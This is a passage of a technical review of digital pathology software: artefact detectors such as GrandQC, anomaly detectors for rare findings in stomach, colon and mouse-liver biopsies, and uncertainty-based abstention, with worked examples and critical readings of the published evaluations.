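GrandQC, which Weng and colleagues released in 2024, uses two networks in sequence. The first separates tissue from background on a low-resolution copy of the slide. The second labels every pixel of that tissue as clean or as one of five classes of artefact: folds, blur, pen marks, air bubbles or slide edges, and dark spots or foreign objects. Analysts outlined artefacts by hand on 420 slides to train the second network. The edges of a blurred area are hard to outline, so Weng and colleagues also blurred parts of sharp images with software, which gave them exact outlines without extra manual work.

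Kanwal and colleagues classify whole patches, each about a twentieth of a millimetre across. They trained five small networks, one each for blood, blur, air bubbles, damaged tissue and folds, and called the combination a mixture of experts. Each network gives the probability that a patch contains the artefact it was trained to detect. The program subtracts the highest of the five probabilities from 1 to get the probability that the patch is clean. If the fold network gives 0.60 and the others give less, the patch has a 0.40 probability of being clean. The best version keeps any patch that scores at least 0.326, so it would keep this one despite the 0.60 probability of a fold. The team chose this low cut-off to avoid discarding useful tissue.

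All the slides used to develop the five networks came from bladder cancer patients at one hospital in Rotterdam: 35 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for testing.

### Scoring the outlines

Developers usually compare a program's outline with a person's by the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × area marked by both / (area marked by the program + area marked by the person)

The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Suppose a fold covers 40 patches of a biopsy. The program marks 40 patches as folded, but only 30 of those are. The Dice score is 2 × 30 / (40 + 40), or 0.75.

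The score for clean tissue in the same biopsy is much higher. The person and the program each label 360 patches clean and agree on 350 of them, which gives 2 × 350 / (360 + 360), or 0.97. Even a program that found no artefacts would score 0.95 for clean tissue, because most of the biopsy is clean, though it would score 0 for the fold.

GrandQC's main result is a Dice score for clean tissue of 0.919 to 0.938, depending on magnification. The test slides contained many artefacts, so a program that marked nothing would probably have scored lower than in the example. The slides came from 80 cases at a hospital in Austria, where a technician deliberately damaged 318 slides by folding the tissue, laying threads across it, trapping air under the cover glass and putting drops of glue on top to spoil the focus. Scores for individual artefacts were lower, partly because the network mislabelled one type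 as another. It labelled about a quarter of the dark-spot and foreign-object area as air bubble or slide edge, which makes no difference if the laboratory masks all these types.

On these slides GrandQC clearly outperformed HistoQC and two other open-source tools at their default settings. Weng and colleagues also cite a Dice score of 0.54 for HistoQC on 49 other slides, and an AUROC of 0.67 for recognising clean tissue. The results all favour trained networks over fixed rules, but none of the comparisons is independent. GrandQC's own developers made the direct comparison, and both cited figures come from papers that introduced competing tools.

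Kanwal and colleagues report a "sensitivity" of 97.93% on their ten test slides, but they use the term for the share of clean patches the program kept, not the share of artefacts it found. Their other figures imply that it let through about 3% of the artefact patches, which is a good result on slides from the hospital where it was trained.

### Slides from other laboratories and organs

The program did much worse on six slides prepared and scanned elsewhere. These are the results for the version that the team judged best:

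| Slide | Dice score | Clean patches kept | Artefact patches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder 1 | 0.909 | 93% | 54% |
| Bladder 2 | 0.784 | 90% | 53% |
| Breast 1 | 0.487 | 55% | 99% |
| Breast 2 | 0.572 | 80% | 45% |
| Skin 1 | 0.532 | 44% | 81% |
| Skin 2 | 0.506 | 24% | 99% |

On the slide with the best Dice score, the program still left in nearly half of the artefact patches. On the second skin slide, it detected almost every artefact but also discarded three quarters of the clean tissue. Some of these errors may come from the annotators' rough outlines. Others occurred because the program labelled breast fat as air bubbles, having had no fat in its training data, and labelled the surface layer of the skin as blood.

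Koparir, Gencer and Sengur (2026), in *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, found the same weakness in a study of folds alone. They photographed 302 teaching specimens of brain, kidney, liver, small intestine and testis from one veterinary faculty in Turkey, producing 1,228 images with folds and 899 without. They kept all images from the same group of slides in either the training set or the test set. Seven networks trained on all five organs classified between 98.4% and 99.5% of images correctly.

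The team then left out one organ at a time from training and tested the networks on it. For small intestine, accuracy fell to between 60% and 80%. One network missed 3 of 213 folded images but classified 115 of 152 clean ones as folded. The lining of the small intestine naturally has many folds and finger-like projections, which the network had never been trained to distinguish from a preparation error.

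Outlining folds was harder than detecting them. The average Dice score was 0.763 and varied widely between images. The classifiers also did worse on GrandQC's public test images, where the most accurate one found 79.7% of the folds and passed 99.5% of the clean images. Another found 91.7% of the folds but passed only 58.4% of the clean images. Teaching slides of normal tissue from a single centre cannot show how often such a program would mistake a tumour for a fold.

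The problem is milder on routine slides. Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026), in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, ran the unmodified GrandQC networks on all 544 biopsy slides that a laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, had scanned on one day. GrandQC processed half of the slides in 24 seconds or less each. It marked at least one pixel as artefact on 97% of the slides, but the median slide had only 1.46% of its tissue marked. A minority of slides were much worse, which raised the mean to 4.7%. On 67 slides (12%), more than 10% of the tissue was marked, and staff would have had to check only those by hand. One slide had to be rescanned because of a stitching error.

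GrandQC also flagged pen marks on 454 of the slides, but a manual check found none. Most of these false marks were tiny, but on 58 slides they covered at least 1% of the tissue. Some coincided with burnt tissue or with the ink that laboratories apply to the edge of a surgical specimen. Pathologists use that ink to see where the surgeon cut, and they look along it for signs that tumour was left behind. A diagnostic algorithm that skipped every supposed pen mark could therefore skip part of that edge.

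The Coimbra study measured how the software fits into a working day rather than its accuracy. Only the software's outlines of pen marks were systematically compared with an expert's. The laboratory does not use diagnostic AI, so the study could not test whether removing the marked areas would have prevented any errors.

### Training on artificial artefacts

Outlining artefacts by hand is slow, and some types are uncommon. Jurgas and colleagues therefore cut real artefacts out of annotated slides and blended them into other slides. The position of each added artefact is known, so every new image comes with its label. The researchers trained networks with and without these extra images and tested them on unaltered slides.

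Across four comparisons, the overall AUROC rose by between 0.011 and 0.030. In one, the AUROC for air bubbles rose most, from 0.858 to 0.965, and in another the AUROC for folds rose from 0.843 to 0.957. The AUROC for ink fell in three of the four. The smallest overall gain, from 0.787 to 0.798, came when the team trained on one collection and tested on another, and it was not statistically significant. Without any added artefacts, the same network had scored 0.917 on its own collection, so moving to new slides lowered the AUROC by far more than the extra training images raised it.

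A pasted artefact may have a faint seam around it, and a network could learn to find the seam instead. Jurgas and colleagues seem to share this concern, as they suggest better filtering at the edges of pasted marker lines. Copying also adds less variety than the number of images suggests. One of their collections had only 14 out-of-focus areas to copy, so pasting them onto a thousand slides would still give the network only 14 originals to learn from.

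Artificial artefacts can also make a test too easy. If developers use the same software to make the training and test images, the detector has already learned the kind of damage it has to find. Some of the evidence on whether artefact detection helps the diagnosis has this problem.

### Whether masking improves the diagnosis

Weng and colleagues tested GrandQC with two existing programs, one for lung cancer and one for colorectal cancer. They ran the programs on areas of benign tissue that contained artefacts. The colorectal program reported tumour in 7 of 33 areas and the lung program in 18 of 105. After GrandQC had masked the artefacts, all 25 false alarms disappeared.

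Masking removed all 25 false alarms, which is strong evidence that it can prevent them. But every area in the test was benign, so masking the whole slide would have given the same result, and the test could not measure how much real tumour the masks would have hidden.

A second experiment used 126 areas of lung tumour and 121 of colorectal tumour. The team used software to blur at least 30% of each area and measured how well the programs outlined the tumour and related tissue. Masking the blur improved accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. However, the team made the blur in much the same way as the artificial blur in GrandQC's training data, with the same range of strengths, so real blur might be harder to detect. Masking also does not help a program find tumour in the masked area, as Weng and colleagues point out, so sensitivity presumably rose because the masked pixels no longer counted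 as misses.

In the third test, a pathologist on the team examined 200 colorectal slides processed by a program that counts individual cells. Judging by eye, the pathologist found that the program had reported false cells where the tissue was damaged and that masking removed them.

Other groups have also measured the effect on diagnosis, with mixed results. Borrecho and colleagues cite work in which removing damaged patches raised the AUROC from 0.88 to between 0.92 and 0.93 for detecting metastases and classifying lung cancer. But in the ovarian cancer experiments described earlier, Mayer and colleagues found almost no benefit from removing poor patches with quality-control software. Their slides were all good enough for diagnosis, so there may have been little to gain. Masking probably helps most on badly damaged slides, where it also hides the most tissue.

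### When the mask covers the tumour

Suppose a prostate biopsy has 400 patches and a fold crosses 40 of them, including the only three that contain tumour. The artefact detector outlines the fold perfectly and masks it. The diagnostic algorithm correctly finds no cancer in the remaining 360 patches and returns "benign", so the patient's cancer is missed even though neither program made a mistake.

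If the three tumour patches were scattered at random, the chance that all of them fell among the 40 masked ones would be about 1 in 1,000. But a small tumour is usually a single cluster and a fold is a continuous band, so the mask tends to hide all three patches or none, and the chance could approach 40 in 400, or 10%.

Masking can still correct a diagnosis when the fold lies outside the tumour. In the earlier attention-pooling example, which had five tumour patches, a fold across ten benign patches lowered the probability of cancer from 83% to 46%. Masking those ten patches would raise it to 86%. If the fold covered the five tumour patches instead, masking them would lower the probability to 12%.

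Whether masking helps also depends on how severe the damage is. In Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues' stress test, mild blur made the model miss about 5% of the tumour patches it had previously classified correctly. Masking all the blurred patches would have made it miss 100% of them. Masking therefore reduces sensitivity more than a defect this mild does, so it makes sense only where the tissue is close to unreadable or tends to cause false alarms.

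A laboratory has other ways to respond, and the best one depends on the cause:

| Response | If the 40 patches are out of focus | If they lie under a fold |
|---|---|---|
| Mask them and report "benign" | Cancer missed | Cancer missed |
| Scan the slide again | Cancer visible if the scanner caused the blur | No change |
| Cut a new section from the block | Cancer visible if it extends to the new section | Cancer visible if it extends to the new section |
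| Report that 360 of 400 patches were analysed | Software still misses it, but the pathologist knows that tissue was left out | Same, although the fold may hide the cancer from the pathologist too |

Rescanning is the easiest remedy, since it uses up no tissue and a scan took 48 seconds on average in Coimbra. But staff cannot always tell from the artefact software's output whether a rescan will work. Borrecho and colleagues point out that blur can come from the scanner or from the mounting medium, and that dark spots can be dirt in the scanner, on the cover glass or on the tissue. They conclude that a person has to review each flagged slide before deciding what to do.

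Cutting a new section can get rid of a fold or tear, but it takes longer, uses up some of the block and samples slightly deeper tissue. A tumour only three patches wide may not extend that deep. The new slide would then show only benign tissue, and the folded slide would be the only evidence of cancer. The laboratory therefore has reason to keep the first slide and have a pathologist examine the fold under a microscope.

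Reporting how much tissue the algorithm analysed takes almost no extra work, because the software already has the numbers. The program by Kanwal and colleagues reports the percentage of each artefact and can compare the share of usable tissue with a chosen minimum. Weng and colleagues suggest a similar threshold, above which a pathologist would review the slide again.

Any such threshold is hard to justify by the amount of tissue alone. The 10% limit in the Coimbra study came mainly from a statistical rule for picking out unusual slides, along with local experts' judgement, and the team describes it as specific to their laboratory. A biopsy with 39 of its 400 patches masked would pass, even if those 39 contained all the cancer. An outline of the masked area is more useful than a percentage because it shows the pathologist where to look.

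The percentage also leaves out tissue that the software never detected. Suppose the biopsy really had 500 patches, but the tissue detector marked 100 of them as background. The report would still give 360 out of 400, or 90%, even though the algorithm analysed only 72% of the biopsy.

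## Tests of detectors for unfamiliar tissue

Artefact software looks for a short list of known defects, so it will not flag a sharp, well-stained image of a lymphoma. Detectors for unfamiliar tissue are built from examples of the tissue a laboratory usually sees. They give each new patch an anomaly score, which measures how much it differs from those examples. Developers don't need slides of rare diseases to build these detectors. This is the main advantage, because nobody can collect slides of every rare disease.

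### Scoring a single patch

Most of these detectors work on the list of features that an encoder computes for each patch. The simplest method measures how far a new patch lies from the familiar patches most like it. If *h* stands for the features of the new patch and *h*₁ to *h*ₖ for those of its *k* nearest familiar patches, the anomaly score is

*A* = [*d*(*h*, *h*₁) + *d*(*h*, *h*₂) + … + *d*(*h*, *h*ₖ)] / *k*

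where *d* is a distance, often 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. In an invented example with *k* = 3, a benign gland lies 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 from its nearest neighbours and scores 0.08. A lymphoma patch lies 0.40, 0.42 and 0.47 from its own and scores 0.43.

The method works whatever shape the range of familiar tissue takes, but the software has to store many familiar patches and compare every new one with them. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, ruled it out because their detector scores individual pixels and the comparison would need too much memory.

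They used the Mahalanobis distance, which replaces the stored examples with a summary of each known class. For class *c*, the distance *D* is given by

*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of the class's features, and *Σ* is a table of how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Suppose one feature tracks stain strength and another tracks nuclear size. Familiar patches typically vary by 3 units in stain and by 1 unit in nuclear size, and the two are unrelated. A patch 3 units from the average in stain alone has a *D* of 1, which is ordinary, while a patch 3 units from the average in nuclear size alone has a *D* of 3, which is unusual. In the standard version, the anomaly score is the distance to the closest class. The formula is designed for classes whose features form a single rounded cloud, so the score can be misleading when a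 class contains several distinct appearances.

Outlier exposure trains a network to separate familiar tissue from a large collection of other images, called auxiliary data. The network outputs *p*, the probability that a patch belongs to the auxiliary data, and training minimises

*L* = −(average of ln(1 − *p*) over familiar patches) − (average of ln *p* over auxiliary patches)

A familiar patch with a *p* of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.11, and one with a *p* of 0.9 adds 2.30. After training, *p* serves as the anomaly score. A detector for stomach biopsies might learn from prostate, kidney and liver slides, in the hope that the features that distinguish these organs from ordinary stomach will also distinguish a rare stomach tumour. This is not guaranteed, for the reasons given in the section on theory, so it has to be tested.

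### How a slide score can hide a small lesion

A pathologist needs one score for the whole slide, so the Charité researchers, whose collection of stomach and colon biopsies was described earlier, averaged the highest 10% of the patches' anomaly scores.

Suppose a biopsy has 200 patches, and its score is the average of the highest-scoring 10%, or 20 patches. Two patches contain a tiny tumour and score 0.9, while the other 198 score 0.2. The biopsy's score is then (2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.27, compared with 0.20 without the tumour. A biopsy with no tumour but with mild changes that raise 20 of its patches to 0.3 would score 0.30 and look more suspicious than the one with the tumour.

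The slide's score depends heavily on the proportion of patches that the tumour covers. A tumour covering 20 of the 200 patches would raise the score to 0.90. On a specimen of 2,000 patches, the two-patch tumour would raise it only from 0.20 to 0.207. Using the highest patch score instead would avoid this dilution, but one speck of dirt could then trigger an alarm. A heatmap of the patch scores still shows the two tumour patches clearly, but someone has to open the slide to see them.

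### A detector for stomach and colon biopsies

*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* is the broadest test of this approach on human biopsies. More than half of its 5,423 slides (2,901) were auxiliary slides from other organs. The main test set contained the 1,973 Charité slides with common findings and the 200 with rarer ones (100 from each organ). Another 349 slides came from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich.

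The team trained separate detectors for stomach and colon. It repeated the training five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the common slides for testing. It did not train the detectors on any of the rare findings used in the test. However, the auxiliary slides included diseased tissue from organs such as breast and lung, so the network may have learned from primary tumours of the kinds that appeared in the test as metastases. That would make those metastases somewhat easier to detect.

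| Test | Stomach AUROC | Colon AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, Charité slides | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Nearest familiar patches, Charité slides | 0.950 | 0.898 |
| Outlier exposure, Munich slides | 0.945 | 0.859 |

The detector gave high scores to carcinomas, lymphomas, sarcomas and metastatic melanomas, and it separated malignant tumours from the common findings better than it separated any other group. This is encouraging, because malignant tumours are also the most dangerous findings to miss. The evidence for any one tumour type is weaker, because many types had only a single slide.

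The detector missed pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration of the colon, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection in which bacteria form a thin, fuzzy line along the colon's surface. It also gave low scores to collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two subtle inflammations. Pathologists usually need special stains to confirm spirochaetosis or either form of colitis. Some other changes are hard to detect because they lie in the arrangement of the glands, which a single patch is too small to show.

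The team ran the detectors without retraining on the Munich slides, which came from a different scanner. Performance held up for stomach but fell for colon. Part of the fall may come from the mix of common findings. Low-grade adenomas made up 35 of the 63 common colon slides from Munich, but about a third of those from the Charité. The team counted these adenomas as common but left them out of training because no sharp boundary separates them from dangerous high-grade ones. If they scored even slightly higher than normal colon, the Munich set would have been harder. The team also excluded Munich slides with pronounced tears unlike those seen in Berlin, so the test does not show how the detector would perform on all of that laboratory's slides.

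### What the detector has to learn from

The Charité team also replaced the auxiliary slides with other images to find out which ones make outlier exposure work. These results come from a single split of the data.

| Auxiliary images | Stomach AUROC | Colon AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.752 | 0.522 |
| Tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas | 0.888 | 0.827 |
| Charité kidney slides only | 0.883 | 0.868 |
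| Charité small-intestine slides only | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| All the Charité slides, including colon or stomach | 0.944 | 0.915 |

The detector trained on photographs did little better than guessing on colon, because a network can distinguish a photograph of a dog from a colon biopsy without learning anything useful about the colon. The public tumour slides were harder to distinguish from the familiar tissue, but they came from other laboratories, so the network could rely on differences in staining or resolution. Small intestine from the same hospital lacked those differences and looked enough like the familiar tissue that the network had to learn that tissue's finer details.

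The nearest-neighbour method needs no auxiliary slides, but its performance depends heavily on the encoder. With an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.739 for stomach and 0.664 for colon. With CTransPath, an encoder pretrained on about 32,000 tissue slides, it reached 0.951 and 0.904 in the same comparison.

The performance of outlier exposure levelled off at about 100 slides of common findings per organ, which a laboratory could gather in routine work.

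### Whether a third of biopsies could skip review

The Charité team concludes that AI could automatically diagnose up to a third of biopsies with common findings "without the risk of missing" rarer and possibly severe diseases. In the LMU press statement *AI in medicine* (2024), co-author Frederick Klauschen says that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases.

Both statements are based on lowering the alarm threshold until the detector flags a chosen share of the anomalous slides, then counting the common slides that still score below it.

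| Anomalous slides flagged | Stomach slides cleared | Colon slides cleared | Colon slides cleared, leaving out the two unrecognised conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The "third" is the figure for stomach alone. If the top row applies to the common slides at the Charité, the detectors would clear 348 of 961 stomach slides and 43 of 1,012 colon slides, or 20% overall. Leaving out the two unrecognised colon conditions raises the overall figure to 29%, which fits Klauschen's range better. Leaving them out is defensible, since one is harmless and pathologists usually need a special stain for the other. But removing just these six slides out of 100 raises the share of colon biopsies cleared from 4% to 22%.

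The more serious problem is the claim that no anomalous slides were missed. The team set each threshold just low enough to flag every anomalous slide in its own collection, which guaranteed this result. A new anomalous slide from the same mixture of diseases would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all 100 slides used to set the threshold.

An independent test would not have established zero risk either. By the calculation used earlier for rare diseases, finding no misses among 200 new anomalous cases would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5%. Each organ had its own threshold and only 100 anomalous slides, which would raise the limit to 3.0%. At that limit, if 100 of every 1,000 biopsies are anomalous, up to three patients per 1,000 could have a rare disease in a biopsy that nobody reads. The limit also assumes that future cases resemble those in the test. For Munich,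 the paper gives only AUROCs, which do not show whether Berlin's thresholds would clear the right slides there.

A low score means only that the tissue resembles one of the common findings. These include bacterial gastritis and low-grade adenomas, which still need to be diagnosed. A second program would have to identify the finding, and it would add its own errors. The paper presents such a combined system as future work.

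### How many alarms a laboratory would get

Most laboratories would more likely use such a detector to flag unusual slides while still reading the rest. To estimate how many of its alarms would be real, we can assume 1,000 biopsies, 100 of them anomalous, and treat the published clearance rates as specificities.

| Detector setting | Anomalies flagged | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
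|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, 95% sensitivity | 95 | 244 | 339 | 28% |
| Stomach, 100% sensitivity | 100 | 574 | 674 | 15% |
| Colon, 95% sensitivity | 95 | 556 | 651 | 15% |
| Colon, 100% sensitivity | 100 | 862 | 962 | 10% |

At 95% sensitivity, 72% of the stomach alarms and 85% of the colon alarms would be false. This can happen even with an AUROC above 0.9 because common findings outnumber anomalies nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If only 6% of biopsies were anomalous, as in the Charité collection without its archive slides, the share of stomach alarms that are true would fall from 28% to 18%.

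The stomach detector would still help a laboratory decide which slides to read first. The 661 biopsies without an alarm would contain 5 anomalies, or 0.8%, compared with 10% among all 1,000. The colon detector would flag about two thirds of biopsies, which is too many to help set priorities. At the highest sensitivity it would flag nearly every biopsy, so a laboratory would gain almost nothing from running it.

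### Pixel-level detection in mouse liver

Drug companies examine animal tissue for signs of toxic damage before they test a drug on people. Graf and colleagues, some employed by the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, built their detector for this work. They used 742 slides of mouse liver from 44 studies and trained a network to label each pixel as healthy tissue, an area without tissue or one of eight known lesions. If a pixel's Mahalanobis distance from its assigned class is too large, the software relabels it as unfamiliar.

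The team tested this on two groups left out of training: apoptosis, in which single cells die and shrink, and artefacts such as dark spots, blur and folds. The software labelled 0.16% of abnormal pixels as healthy, averaged across the types of abnormality, and 0.35% of healthy pixels as abnormal. It labelled about 30% of the unfamiliar pixels as healthy when the anomaly score was the network's top probability, and about 0.1% when the score was the Mahalanobis distance.

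Detectors usually apply one cut-off to all tissue, chosen so that, for example, 99% of familiar pixels pass. Most of those pixels show healthy tissue, so the cut-off suits healthy tissue but rejects many known lesions, whose scores are more spread out. Graf and colleagues instead gave each class its own cut-off.

| Error | One threshold for all classes | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesion flagged as unfamiliar | 28.1% | 3.6% |
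| Unfamiliar pixel labelled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Unfamiliar pixel labelled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Separate thresholds make it easier for a detector to name known lesions, but they also make it mislabel unfamiliar tissue more often. This trade-off is reasonable in toxicology, because a pathologist will examine any area marked as abnormal. It would be less acceptable in a program that writes part of a patient's report.

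The test of unfamiliar tissue was small, with 29 annotated regions of apoptosis and 49 of artefacts. Artefacts made up about 85% of the pixels, so the combined figures mostly show that the software can recognise dirt, folds and blur. The software also flagged some dying cells that the annotators had missed and a pathologist later confirmed, which is better evidence that it can find a subtle lesion.

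A low error rate per pixel can also still mean many false alarms. The test set had 299 million healthy pixels, so an error rate of 0.35% amounts to about a million pixels, and nearly every slide could contain a few false alarms. On six slides from untreated animals, most of the false alarms were tiny or lay at the tissue's edge. The team suggests filtering these out, but a filter for small areas would need careful testing because the system also has to find single dying cells. The software also flagged some healthy liver because the cells had stored less glycogen (the liver's reserve of sugar) than most of the training tissue.

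Laboratory mice are bred to be alike and all the slides showed one organ, so slides from a human clinic would show far more harmless variation. Speed is also an obstacle, because the most accurate version needs an estimated 83 minutes per slide. A faster version takes about 3 minutes but mistakes twice as many unfamiliar pixels for known lesions.

### A detector that needs one slide per diagnosis

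Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, avoid training altogether. Their detector, ZIO, uses foundation models that have learned to give a tissue image and its written description similar features. For each known diagnosis, ZIO averages the features of one example slide with those of phrases naming the disease. The result is a prototype, *w*. A new slide with features *z* gets the score

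*s* = the largest of *z* · *w*₁, *z* · *w*₂, …, *z* · *w*ₘ

where *m* is the number of known diagnoses and each product measures how similar the slide is to one prototype. The software flags the slide if even its best match is poor.

In the main experiment, the known diagnoses were the two most common types of lung cancer, and cancers from other organs were unfamiliar. The lung slides came from CPTAC, a public collection, and the unfamiliar slides came from CPTAC, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and PLCO, a large screening trial. One version of ZIO used an encoder that summarises the whole slide, and the other used an encoder that summarises each patch. The "accepted" columns give the share of unfamiliar slides that would pass as lung cancer at a threshold that accepts 95% of the real lung cancers.

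| Unfamiliar cancer | AUROC, slide encoder | Accepted | AUROC, patch encoder | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, CPTAC | 0.951 | 25% | 0.866 | 53% |
| Breast, PLCO | 0.957 | 27% | 0.964 | 16% |
| Breast, TCGA | 0.955 | 23% | 0.901 | 44% |
| Colon, CPTAC | 0.987 | 6% | 0.812 | 80% |
| Colon, PLCO | 0.988 | 7% | 0.963 | 19% |
| Colon, TCGA | 0.967 | 22% | 0.917 | 43% |
| Pancreas, CPTAC | 0.966 | 19% | 0.965 | 16% |
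| Pancreas, TCGA | 0.972 | 17% | 0.888 | 53% |

The slide encoder gave fairly steady AUROCs, but about a quarter of the breast cancers would still be mistaken for lung cancer. With the patch encoder, results for the same disease depended heavily on the collection. For example, 80% of the colon cancers from CPTAC would be mistaken for lung cancer, compared with 19% of those from PLCO.

One possible reason is that slides from another collection differ in preparation as well as disease, which gives a detector an extra difference to recognise. Breast and colon cancers from CPTAC, the source of the lung slides, were the hardest for the patch encoder. Pancreatic cancers showed the opposite pattern, so preparation cannot fully explain the results. The patch encoder's AUROC also depended on the choice of example slide, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for CPTAC colon cancers over 30 random choices.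 Using 50 examples per diagnosis instead of one raised the average from 0.81 to 0.85.

A harder test used TCGA's lung cancers as the familiar tissue and other lung slides as the unfamiliar tissue. ZIO reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on slides without cancer and 0.87 on rare lung cancers. It did worst on the rare cancers, which are the closest match to the clinical problem. The familiar and unfamiliar slides again came from different collections, so differences in preparation may explain some of the separation.

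Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO with 40 other detectors, and ZIO had the highest average AUROC with both the slide encoder and the patch encoder. On the CPTAC pancreatic cancers, ZIO's AUROC was 0.97 with the slide encoder and 0.96 with the patch encoder. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.62 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.84 and 0.78 for outlier exposure, and 0.81 and 0.49 for nearest neighbours.

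The comparison may make ZIO look better than it is. The version of outlier exposure tested against it learned only from kidney cancers, and in the Charité experiments kidney slides alone were a poor substitute for a varied collection. The rival methods also used a network designed for images, which the researchers adapted to accept a single list of features. They chose it because many of the methods were developed for that type of network, but pathology classifiers usually use something simpler at this stage.

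A laboratory still needs slides of its own to use the "training-free" detector, because someone has to set the threshold using a reasonable number of known cases, prepared and scanned in the usual way.

### Rebuilding the image with diffusion

Another family of detectors tries to redraw the patch. A diffusion model learns to remove artificial noise from familiar images. To test a new patch *x*, the software first mixes it with noise:

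*noisy patch* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *noise*

where *a* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The model then removes the noise and the software compares the result with the original. As *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains for brain and abdominal scans, the model should rebuild a familiar image well and an unfamiliar one badly, so the difference serves as the anomaly score.

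Adding too little noise leaves much of a tumour visible, so the model may restore it, but adding too much also removes the patient's normal details, and the model then changes even healthy tissue.

The Charité paper cites a 2024 study by Linmans and colleagues that applied this method to breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. Diffusion is slow because the model removes noise in many small steps, so the study used faster sampling to process the whole test set of Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph-node slides. *Pathology-Informed Latent Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection in Lymph Node Metastasis* (2025) addresses the same task with a model that works on compressed images and uses added knowledge of pathology.

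Lymph nodes are a relatively easy test, because their normal tissue is mostly one kind of cell and the detector has only one kind of abnormality to find. A stomach biopsy has many normal appearances and dozens of possible diseases. The Charité team also tried an autoencoder, an older method that compresses a patch and rebuilds it, which had an AUROC of 0.637 on stomach slides and 0.656 on colon slides. The team attributed these low scores to the great variety of its familiar tissue. The result does not apply directly to diffusion models, which produce much better images, but they face the same variety.

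*Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) compares 23 methods and reports that conventional detectors are less effective on pathology images because the images often repeat the same patterns while the abnormal areas are complex and varied. Graf and colleagues avoided methods that rebuild the image, partly because of the computing time and partly because a model may learn to rebuild unfamiliar tissue too well, which would give a tumour a low anomaly score.

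### Finding disease and monitoring an algorithm

Developers build anomaly detectors either to find disease or to monitor whether a diagnostic algorithm is working within its limits. A disease detector should ignore artefacts. GrandQC marked at least one artefact on 97% of the slides in Coimbra, so a disease detector that reacted to every artefact would raise an alarm on almost every slide, and pathologists would soon ignore the alarms. A monitor, however, has to react to artefacts that can make the algorithm fail.

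| What is on the slide | Detector meant to find rare disease | Monitor of a diagnostic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A small fold over benign tissue | No alarm | Alarm if such folds cause errors |
| A sharp image of a lymphoma that the algorithm never learned | Alarm | Alarm |
| A harmless variant that the algorithm handles correctly | No alarm | No alarm |
| An ordinary finding, scanned on a new machine | No alarm | Alarm if accuracy drops on that machine |

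*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) distinguishes semantic shifts from covariate shifts in its tests of detectors. A semantic shift introduces something outside the known classes, such as a lymphoma, while a covariate shift changes how a known class looks, as a new scanner or blur does. A single AUROC that combines the two could make a detector look good at finding disease when it mainly finds poor scans.

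The same method can look for abnormalities or artefacts, depending on what the developers treat as familiar. Some projects use diffusion models to find metastases, while *DiffusionQC* (2026) uses one to find artefacts and reports better results than existing tools with far fewer annotations. Graf and colleagues put artefacts and dying cells in the same unfamiliar class, and their software placed the artefacts farthest from the known tissue, well beyond the dying cells. Flagging both suits a safety check, but if a badly prepared batch came from the animals on the highest dose, the share of liver classed as abnormal would rise for reasons unrelated to the drug.

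The Charité detector neither ignores artefacts nor detects them reliably enough to warn of poor image quality. It scored patches with artefacts above familiar patches 76% of the time for stomach and 81% for colon, whereas a detector that ignored artefacts would do so only half the time. The figures for patches with real anomalies were higher, at 91% for stomach and 90% for colon, and the team took this difference as a sign that artefacts had not driven its results.

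A laboratory could run an artefact program alongside a disease detector and show the two alarms separately, because they require different responses. A damaged slide may need only a new scan or section, but unfamiliar tissue on a good slide has to go to a pathologist.

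## Tests of uncertainty scores and of algorithms that decline to answer

The detectors described so far run alongside the diagnostic model. Developers can also do without a separate detector by measuring how uncertain the diagnostic model's answer is and having the software withhold the answer when the uncertainty is too high. This is called abstention, and the case then goes to the pathologist without a result from the software. It works only if wrong answers tend to come with high uncertainty.

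### How to measure a model's uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the model's top probability. A slide with a 55% probability of cancer is more doubtful than one with 99%. Using the top probability requires no extra computation, but as the softmax example showed, it can be high for tissue that the model never learned.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually on the same slides. Each network starts from different random numbers and ends up slightly different. The average of their predicted probabilities is the answer, and the spread around that average is the uncertainty score. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

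Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, computes a probability, and repeats this with new random selections. If *T* runs give the probabilities *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, with an average of *μ*, the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

*U* = √{[(*y*₁ − *μ*)² + (*y*₂ − *μ*)² + … + (*y*ₜ − *μ*)²] / *T*}

Other methods alter the image between runs, for example by rotating it, or give one network several output branches.

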